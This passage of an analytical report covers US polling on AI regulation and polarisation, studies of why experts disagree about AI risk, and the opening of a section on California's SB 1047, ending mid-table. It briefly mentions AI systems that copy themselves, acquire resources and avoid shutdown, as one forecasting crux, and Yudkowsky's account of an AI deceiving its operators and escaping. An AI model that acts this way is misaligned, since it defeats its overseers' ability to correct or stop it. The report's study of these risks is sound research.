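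The YouGov gap is probably so large because the question measures strength of feeling. A Republican who considers the risks fairly serious is not counted in the 29 per cent, but may want much the same precautions as a Democrat in the 53 per cent.

Fear of extinction is common in both parties. Seventeen per cent of Politico's respondents thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this group was evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. About half of all respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Trump voters leaned slightly towards a pause, with 44 per cent in favour and 40 per cent wanting to keep building, though that lead is too small to be sure of.

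Support for caution weakened when the poll mentioned the race with other countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Many people, and Trump's voters in particular, wanted to keep the lead over China. The poll shows that Trump voters care more about China and are less keen on a pause, but it doesn't establish that fear of China drives the polarisation, as Goddard suggests in the headline. Some of them may have rejected a pause for other reasons and then found China a convenient argument.

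AP-NORC found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement when it asked what the government's priorities should be. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, with little difference between the parties. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to stress the environment.

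### How much depends on who is president

The Pew Research Center has the longest series of comparable figures on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021. In 2023, under President Biden, 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the figures were 50 per cent and 51 per cent.

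Three-quarters of the increase in Democratic concern about AI came before Trump returned to office. Concern rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023, under a Democratic president, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause than which party held the White House. The Republican figures do fit the idea that each party worries about AI when the other is in power.

The president's party seems to matter more when people judge who should regulate AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted it a lot or somewhat, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust the European Union (54 per cent compared with a third). Few of these people can have compared American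 and European AI law, so many were probably saying what they thought of Trump, or of European government in general.

Other polls suggest that Democrats have also replaced Republicans as the party more worried about the dangers of AI. In August 2023, 78 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to *Poll* (2023), a report by the radio station WIOD. Three years later, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see a risk of extinction. In June 2024 Jungherr and colleagues found more support for an immediate halt to AI development among Republicans than among Democrats, but in September 2026 Politico found more support for a pause among Harris voters than among Trump voters. These polls used different questions, so the levels are not comparable, but the wording is less likely to explain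 a change in which party was more worried.

The gap between the parties may have widened very quickly in 2026. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll in late September, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Between the two polls, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump rejected the idea because of China. Zaller's model predicts such a fall among Republicans, but the two pollsters used different samples. A good test would need one pollster to have asked the same question before and after Trump's response.

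Views of AI companies have also divided by party. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the difference was 12 points. Axios reports widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X as well. The gaps for TikTok and X are weak evidence about AI, because Trump's efforts to keep TikTok running and Elon Musk's ownership of X gave people other reasons to take sides.

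Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of 1 point and an overall rank of 15th, compared with 68th for OpenAI. It had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. One possible explanation is that Republicans have warmed to companies on good terms with the president rather than to AI companies in general. But Anthropic is only one company, and its reputation for caution may appeal to people in both parties.

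Together, the polls suggest that Trump's return explains a good part of the Republican change and much of the difference in trust, but only a little of the rise in Democratic concern. If so, Republicans should become more worried about AI when a Democrat next becomes president, even if the technology and the law stay the same.

### Jobs, safety and ideology

Party differences are clearer when the subject is the economy. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, describes four sets of beliefs, based on answers to questions about prices, product quality, and whether AI would help workers do their jobs or replace them. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers.

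A significant part of the public expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These people preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt, while optimists leaned towards helping workers adapt. According to Dolan, policies that delay job losses might include heavy regulation of businesses or bans on some automated systems, and policies that help workers adapt might include retraining.

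The researchers grouped people by their beliefs rather than by party, so their method did not create the match with party lines that they found. But their survey could not show whether voters had copied their leaders, as Dolan suggests, or formed their own views of AI.

These results are compatible with AP-NORC's finding that both parties want workers protected, because people can share that aim and still disagree about whether workers are in danger. In the Annenberg survey, 50 per cent of employed Democrats and 32 per cent of employed Republicans were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

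In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found much less division over how to regulate AI. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

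Safety mattered most to people, who chose a proposal aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and one aimed at innovation about 44 per cent. These figures understate the preference, because the two proposals in a pair had the same aim in roughly 43 per cent of cases. When the aims differed, about 60 per cent must have picked safety. Americans shared this preference and also favoured government over technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

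Lundgren and Tallberg expected people on the left to favour rules developed by government more than people on the right did. They found no such difference, and ideology did not predict general support for regulation either. By contrast, Chueri and Törnberg found that politicians in 33 parliaments were divided along left-right lines over AI's effects on work. The results may differ because voters are less divided than their politicians, or because safety is less ideological than jobs.

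This result has limits as evidence about the American debate. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. They did not ask about party, and someone with conservative economic views may still dislike Trump. The comparison also combined seven countries, so the average could have hidden a division found only among Americans. Every proposal was a form of regulation, so respondents who wanted no new rules still had to choose one. They could rate both proposals low, but even the less popular kinds of proposal scored above the midpoint of the scale on average.

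### Party leaders and their voters

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a government security review. About a week later the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, asked 1,007 likely voters about "a formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 64 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats supported it. If respondents understood the review to be compulsory, most Republican voters supported a stricter policy than Trump's order.

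Republican leaders and voters are also at odds over pre-emption. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) report that 62 per cent of American voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. In their experiment with candidates, the issue mattered most in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024. Voters of both parties there took a very negative view of a Republican candidate who supported pre-emption. In the most Democratic states, Republican voters preferred such a candidate. Supporting pre-emption is therefore most likely to hurt Republican politicians in states that reliably elect them, where a challenger from their own party may be a bigger threat than a Democrat.

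Many Republican voters do not seem to know that they disagree with Trump about AI. In *Trump and AI*, 73 per cent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but only 42 per cent thought Trump put innovation first, and 28 per cent thought he put safety first. While 77 per cent approved of his work as president, only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy. Another 18 per cent disapproved of it, and 42 per cent were unsure. Voters who learn more about his position might turn against it, though the research on party cues suggests that some would instead adopt it.

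Democratic leaders are closer to their voters on regulation, but this has gained them little trust. AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, and 23 per cent of adults chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters chose their own party. In July the Pew Research Center (2026) had found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

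Other polls have disagreed about which party voters prefer on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small advantage. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a week. More probably, many people had no firm view of which party was better, so the results varied with the wording and the sample.

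Politicians in both parties can be accused of doing too little about AI's risks. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking those risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, even Republicans were divided on whether the government's policies would ensure that AI is used properly, while most Democrats and independents doubted it.

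Some of the distance between politicians and voters may have more to do with class than with party. Lundgren and Tallberg compared the general public with highly educated people who had high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. This better-off group put less weight on safety relative to innovation, and more on government control relative to control by technology firms. Politicians and their advisers mostly come from this group, so they may find arguments for innovation more persuasive than their voters do.

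### Thin opinions, wording and sponsors

People often answer a pollster's question without having thought about it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67 per cent disapproved, which left almost nobody undecided. In *Trump and AI*, from the same month, 19 per cent approved, 52 per cent disapproved and 29 per cent were not sure. The samples differ, but the most likely explanation is that only one of the polls made it easy to answer "not sure". If so, more than a quarter of people will take a side on the president's AI policy when pressed, and a few days of news could change their answer.

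The choice of alternatives can also change the result dramatically, as polls on halting AI development show.

| Poll | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove AI safe | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause, rather than continuing because of AI's benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | A stop until someone can evaluate safety, as one of four options | 30% |

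Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of Americans want AI development to stop and another 47 per cent want it to slow down. Some of the second group would probably have chosen to stop if slowing down had not been an option. A campaigner could use the same poll to say that 77 per cent want AI development to slow or stop, or that only 30 per cent want to stop it.

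Answers to questions about the race with China depend just as much on wording. Fox News found in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75 per cent of each party preferred "a careful controlled approach" to being first with extremely powerful AI. Time reports that the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. This made caution sound like a way to beat America's enemies. Respondents were split when Politico told them that caution might mean falling behind those enemies.

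Support for rules in general is also weak evidence of support for any particular rule. In 2025, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Gallup did not ask which rules they meant. When Fox News asked who should regulate AI, respondents split between the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent), Congress (24 per cent) and the president (11 per cent). Someone who wants the industry to regulate itself and someone who wants an act of Congress can both tell a pollster that they favour careful development. Surveys that first give people both sides' arguments come closer to measuring considered opinion.

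Several of the highest figures come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had called for a pause in its 2023 open letter, and the Institute for Family Studies, which published Toscano and Stone's survey, opposes pre-emption. Even an honest poll can favour the position of the organisation running it, because the organisation chooses the questions and the alternatives offered.

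Toscano and Stone defend their survey by noting that some respondents complained it was biased in favour of AI. These complaints show that some respondents strongly disliked AI, but they don't show that the questions were neutral. About 80 per cent of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, a proposal that few people would oppose unless the question mentioned its drawbacks.

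Another part of their survey is more convincing because the answers varied. About 70 per cent of respondents wanted large fines for a company whose AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide or gave a terrorist instructions, but only 43 per cent wanted them if the AI gave a student wrong answers. Respondents were evidently weighing the harm rather than approving any punishment of AI companies.

The finding that most Republican voters want some regulation does not depend on these sponsors. Annenberg and Gallup, which have no comparable stake in AI law, also found that majorities of Republicans favoured regulation, though Annenberg's majority was only 53 per cent. The AI Policy Institute's figure of 64 per cent for a formal review lies between their results. The sponsored polls cannot establish how much voters would give up for a rule, since a respondent can support a safety review without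 paying for it, waiting longer for a new medicine or voting against their own party.

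## Evidence on what the two sides disagree about

Opinion surveys show that most people want some rules for AI, but not why people who debate AI professionally disagree so sharply about its dangers. The right measurements could settle that disagreement if it is about present facts, but not if it is about values.

Researchers have looked for the source of the disagreement by analysing arguments from a podcast, paying forecasters to argue with each other for two months, and comparing founding texts. Their studies compare people who fear AI with people who are less worried about it, a division that partly overlaps with the one between supporters and opponents of regulation. Brockman, for example, has called for limits on superintelligence after funding a campaign against state AI laws.

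### Taking podcast arguments apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 491 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which features long interviews with researchers, executives and writers. They treated each opinion as a conclusion supported by a chain of premises and sorted the premises into five types.

| Type of premise | Example from a guest |
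|---|---|
| Current fact | Formal checks on software never give complete certainty |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually |
| Cause and effect | Gradual progress lets engineers add safeguards as they go |
| Definition | True connection means being deeply seen and understood |
| Value | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI |

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced the final one. The models also added premises that a guest had not stated but that the argument needed. For example, when the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanent safety would require software with no bugs for a century or more, the models added his unstated assumption that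 nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise.

To find the disagreements, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different guest. Existential risk produced 9,182 pairs, and the models classified 82 per cent of them as contradictory. The models then identified the premises that clashed and checked whether each clash would disappear if the guests settled another one. A clash that would remain is a "root" of the disagreement.

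The table shows the share of roots that belong to each type. The figure in brackets is that type's share of all the premises in the arguments. The two shares would be equal if every type were equally likely to cause a clash.

| What the roots concerned | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
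| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The 33.4 per cent for values in the last column is a share of all clashes about companionship, not only of roots.

On existential risk, causes and forecasts accounted for two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Guests stated many facts, but their opponents seldom contradicted them. Still, the paper's summary that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts" is too strong, because nearly a fifth of the roots concerned current facts. Facts accounted for more of the disagreement than values did.

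The argument about jobs is mostly about whether AI will follow earlier technologies, which destroyed some jobs and created others, and people will eventually find out. The argument about companionship is harder to settle. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that 80 per cent of conversations with its chatbot left users feeling better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman could accept that figure and still object to AI on dating apps, because he argued that real human contact is preferable. Values and definitions carried more weight in the companionship debate, but that could be due to chance, since the debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

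### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun concluded on the podcast that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and that engineers can manage them step by step. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The models found seven points where their arguments conflict, three of which are root disagreements.

One of the root disagreements is about how AI will develop. LeCun expects engineers to build systems about as clever as a cat before they build anything cleverer than a person, which would give them time to add safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves, while malicious people interfere with them. The four disagreements that were not roots all follow from this one, including whether more capable AI will be easier or harder to control.

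The two sides also disagree about a causal question, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop any that went wrong. LeCun argued that they could, because many developers will build AI at the same time. Yampolskiy's argument implies that this would not help against a disaster that leaves no survivors to try again.

The third root is whether the history of technology is a guide to AI. LeCun said that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy thought that pattern irrelevant to risks that allow no second chance. The models classified this as a dispute about current facts, but nobody can look up the answer. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree about every past technology and still disagree about whether AI resembles them. If the models often classified disputes like this one as factual, the figure of 19 per cent for facts is too high.

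It could also be too low, because the method detects a disagreement only where both guests talked about the same thing. LeCun said that a language model gives no meaningful help in building a biological weapon beyond what search engines and libraries provide. For a legislator considering compulsory safety tests, that claim may be the most important thing he said. Yampolskiy's argument was about control and did not mention biological weapons, so the models recorded no disagreement.

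The two conclusions are also not quite opposites, since most people believe both that nobody can guarantee a safe flight and that the risk of flying is acceptable. Koçak and colleagues say that LeCun and Yampolskiy do not differ in values, because both regard extinction as unacceptable. But people who share that view can still disagree about how large a chance of extinction to accept in return for AI's benefits. Rinehart, for example, is willing to accept a large one.

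### How far to trust the percentages

The sample is one podcast, whose host chose the guests. The guests include some of the best-known people on each side of the argument about AI, but legislators and lobbyists, who do most of the arguing about regulation, might reason differently. Koçak and colleagues note that the show focuses on scientific and technological arguments, which probably raises the share of causal disputes and lowers the share of moral ones.

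Pairing people who never met also means comparing interviews given years apart. One published comparison pairs OpenAI's Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who appeared more than 300 episodes earlier. Some apparent disagreements about facts and forecasts may exist only because AI changed between the interviews.

Two doctoral students checked arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries, and were mostly satisfied. In the first test, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. With a later version of the output, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. But both tests used the same 30 summaries, and the students did not check the models' later decisions about which premises clash and which clashes are roots, which also affect the percentages.

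People often leave their values unstated, which is a harder problem. The models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value premises, compared with about 9 per cent of the factual ones. A guest who spends two hours talking about how AI works gives a model little evidence of how they would weigh one person's lost job against another's cheaper medicine.

Values sometimes mattered more when guests argued about what to do than when they argued about risk. Altman and Dalio both expected many jobs to disappear. Altman thought the change would make society richer and was no cause for concern, while Dalio wanted governments to treat it as an emergency. Two of the four roots of their disagreement were causal questions about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether displaced workers would find new jobs without help from policy. The other two were questions of value, including whether a change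 that benefits people on average requires urgent action for those it harms.

Some opinions about policy do depend on evidence. The economist Paul Krugman, for example, rejected a universal basic income because robots were not taking all the jobs, and said he might reconsider if they were. His disagreement with the investor Kai-Fu Lee stemmed from different views on whether large-scale job losses had begun and whether they were coming. Other opinions do not depend on evidence, and six published comparisons are too few to show which kind is more common.

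### Two months of argument between forecasters

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk look for the source of their disagreement (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven were worried about an AI catastrophe. These were mostly AI safety researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were not very worried, and nine of them were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events.

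The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls with members of the other group. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view and look for "cruxes", events that would change their minds. Median time spent was 80 hours in the unworried group and 31 hours in the worried group.

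The two groups' estimates barely changed. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the unworried group's median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. At the end, the highest estimate among the unworried was 2 per cent and the lowest among the worried was 2.4 per cent, so the two groups' estimates still did not overlap.

In a final survey, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. The worried group knew that the unworried group thought killing everyone would be very hard and that it distrusted long chains of theory. The unworried group could explain why AI systems with many different goals might all seek power and resources.

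Part of the small convergence came from events outside the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because the public and policymakers had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Their forecasts of catastrophe therefore took expected regulation into account, which complicates using such numbers to argue about a law. A worried researcher might lower an estimate because they expect governments to act, and an opponent of regulation might then quote the lower number as a reason for governments not to act.

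The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on the best of them. The table shows the median answers for five events that might happen by 2030.

| Event | How likely it was (worried / unworried) | Estimate of catastrophe if it happened (worried / unworried) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
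| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| The US government requires tests before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% |

Apart from the first event, the events that would most change one group's views would do little to change the other's. The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Relying on them could be sensible, because a respected colleague who changes position has probably learned something new. It could also be group loyalty, and the study cannot separate the two.

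The first event was one of the best shared cruxes, but learning what evaluators had found by 2030 would be expected to narrow a typical gap between a worried and an unworried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues give two explanations for such a small effect: what happens by 2030 may be weak evidence about 2100, and someone who starts at 0.1 per cent cannot expect to move far without contradicting their own estimate.

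The answers about compulsory testing are the most relevant to regulation. The groups had very different expectations of whether the government would require tests, yet the median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if it did. They may still have thought tests were useful. A testing law might make AI safer, but its passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough for Congress to act, and the two effects could cancel out. Participants also spent no more than ten minutes on the question. The median participant in each group also would not have changed their estimate if one party's supporters became at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority.

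Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing and how the world works. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the unworried group's was 2450. The worried group put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the unworried group at 30 per cent.

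The unworried participants started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinctions that followed when humans arrived on most continents, and expected an AI more intelligent than us to be similarly dangerous. They were also more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with many steps, while the unworried participants wanted demonstrations.

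The podcast study includes a sharper example of this disagreement. Andreessen argued that fears of extinction are speculation because nobody can test them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in detail how an AI system might deceive its operators and escape. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types do not distinguish disagreements about what is true from disagreements about what counts as a good reason to believe something.

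### How the forecasts have turned out

Most of the collaboration's questions run until 2030, so nobody can score them fully yet. The unworried group came from an earlier tournament, held in 2022, which provides some evidence on who forecasts AI better. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

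Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues report that superforecasters in the tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

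These results are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' doubts about rapid progress, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. The unworried participants already thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. Their low estimates of extinction risk depended at least as much on what they thought AI would do, and on how hard they thought it would be to kill everyone, as on doubts about rapid progress.

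The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament and the collaboration, now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its experts may also be too cautious in forecasting AI progress. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

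Superforecasters have moved closer to the experts on how important AI is likely to be by 2040. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had put to the same people nine months earlier, asking them to rate that importance on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. But the panel's experts were not recruited for being worried about AI, so this is not the convergence that the 2023 collaboration looked for.

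The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and at 10 per cent if it was rapid.

Expectations about capabilities therefore matter a great deal to estimates of risk. But a fivefold difference is far too small to explain the gap in the 2023 collaboration, where the worried group's final estimate was more than 150 times the unworried group's. Although the comparison is rough, since the people and definitions were different, it suggests that most of that gap would remain even if the two groups agreed on how fast AI will improve.

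In the same survey, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They put the chance of AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70 per cent, compared with the experts' 62 per cent. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can therefore still have good reason to want safety rules.

METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported some progress in measuring whether AI can do AI research, but significant disagreement about what the results imply (METR, 2025). Some people expect automated research to transform the economy, while others doubt its effects would be so dramatic.

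It is also unclear whether a single probability can express what people believe about an unprecedented event. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a six-sided die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at one in six, while someone who counts every possible star would say four in six. Both have the same evidence but treat the uncertain sides differently. Some of the gap between estimates of 0.1 and 25 per cent may have a similar cause.

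### The futures behind the arguments

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) takes a more interpretive approach, using one founding text to represent each of three groups. The texts are *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for people who fear extinction; Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, for the accelerationists; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, for critics of present harms. The paper compares what each text says about the future, society and its values, the role of science, and how much power people have to change course.

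The texts describe different futures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants humanity to survive and proposes an internationally controlled "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen wants endless growth through free markets, and sees entrepreneurs as the main agents of progress and regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities, and argues that they should be able to refuse a harmful system even if it works. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that the policy disagreements rest on conflicting ideas about who should hold power and how society should make decisions.

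They also argue that all three groups treat the future as fixed unless people adopt that group's remedy. This is less convincing, because anyone who warns that AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist is assuming that people can change the outcome. The criticism fits Andreessen better, since he treats growth through markets as the only route to a good future.

Three texts are too few to represent three movements. Manifestos are written to rally supporters around a vision, so any analysis of them will find visions. Oldenburg and Papyshev also do not establish how such ideas reach governments. The study is better evidence of what people on each side hope for than of why a particular legislator votes against a bill.

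### Whether values lie underneath

All three methods suggest that present facts are not the main source of disagreement about AI's dangers. The podcast guests clashed over facts less often than over causes and forecasts. Forecasters who agreed that powerful AI was coming could still differ enormously about what it would do. The founding texts all predict that AI will transform society, but they argue for different outcomes. The podcast guests and the forecasters also disagreed among themselves about what counts as good evidence.

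Studies using different methods reach different conclusions about the role of values. Koçak and colleagues find few value disagreements at the root of the argument about extinction, whereas Oldenburg and Papyshev find opposing visions of society. Koçak and colleagues defend their result by noting that the adversarial collaboration also traced the disagreement to forecasts and ideas about cause and effect, even though its participants had months to reveal any hidden values.

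That support is weaker than it looks, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely a catastrophe was, and a person's values should not affect that estimate. If they had asked how many years of medical progress people would give up to halve the risk, they might have heard an argument about values. The founding texts have the opposite bias, because their writers set out to say what they value. The podcast allowed both kinds of argument, so it is probably the best of the three sources on the dispute about risk.

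The 11 per cent figure for values is probably too low for the dispute about regulation. Altman and Dalio differed over values when they argued about whether a problem called for urgent action. In the 2023 experiment on content moderation, Republicans and Democrats who agreed that a headline was false still disagreed about removing it. Nobody has run an equivalent study on AI by giving supporters and opponents of a safety law the same forecast of danger and counting how many change their minds about the law.

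People can also disagree about the danger and agree about the response. One of the unworried participants in the 2023 collaboration wrote that governments should respond in the same way whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both were "too damn high".

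## Evidence on what polarisation does to the quality of discussion

People with very different views of AI's dangers can still discuss them usefully. In a good discussion, people give reasons for what they want, respond to what their opponents said, make claims that others can check, change their minds when the evidence changes, and consider several policy options. A debate can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, a campaigner might give careful reasons for opposing a clause that is not in the bill.

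### Measuring the quality of a debate

Political scientists can apply some of these tests with the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues introduced in 2003 to score parliamentary speeches. For each demand a speaker makes, trained readers record whether the speaker gives reasons, connects them to the demand and appeals to the common good. They also record how respectfully the speaker treats counterarguments and whether the speaker offers a compromise. A legislator who called an AI bill a disaster without saying why would score nothing for reasons. One who explained why audits are harder for small companies to afford, and proposed exempting them, would score better on reasons and compromise.

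The index measures how people argue rather than whether they are right, so a well-reasoned speech about a clause that isn't in the bill could score highly. It also scores speeches one at a time, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers have used it on parliaments and citizens' forums, but no well-known study applies it to the debate over AI regulation. To find out whether polarisation makes that debate worse, they could compare scores from before and after the debate polarised, or from similar bills that divided people to different degrees. For now the evidence comes mostly from individual episodes, and it is hard to tell what caused the bad arguments in them.

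### What SB 1047 required and what people said about it

The best-documented episode is the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Scott Wiener. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, so the fight did not begin along party lines. Fortune (2024) reports that the bill set AI safety experts against some of the technology industry's top venture capitalists, and that Wiener said he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

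The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to developers who used more than $100 million worth of computing to train a model, or more than $10 million worth to fine-tune (further train) one of those models. It required them to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety plan, assess the model's dangers before release and hire an independent auditor every year. It also banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations.

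Many people misdescribed California's AI safety bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compares four of the opponents' claims with the bill's text. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) answered two leading opponents, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and made some claims of his own.

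| Claim | The text at the time | The final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse (Y Combinator) | A penalty for perjury, which requires a wilful lie | Civil penalties for false statements |
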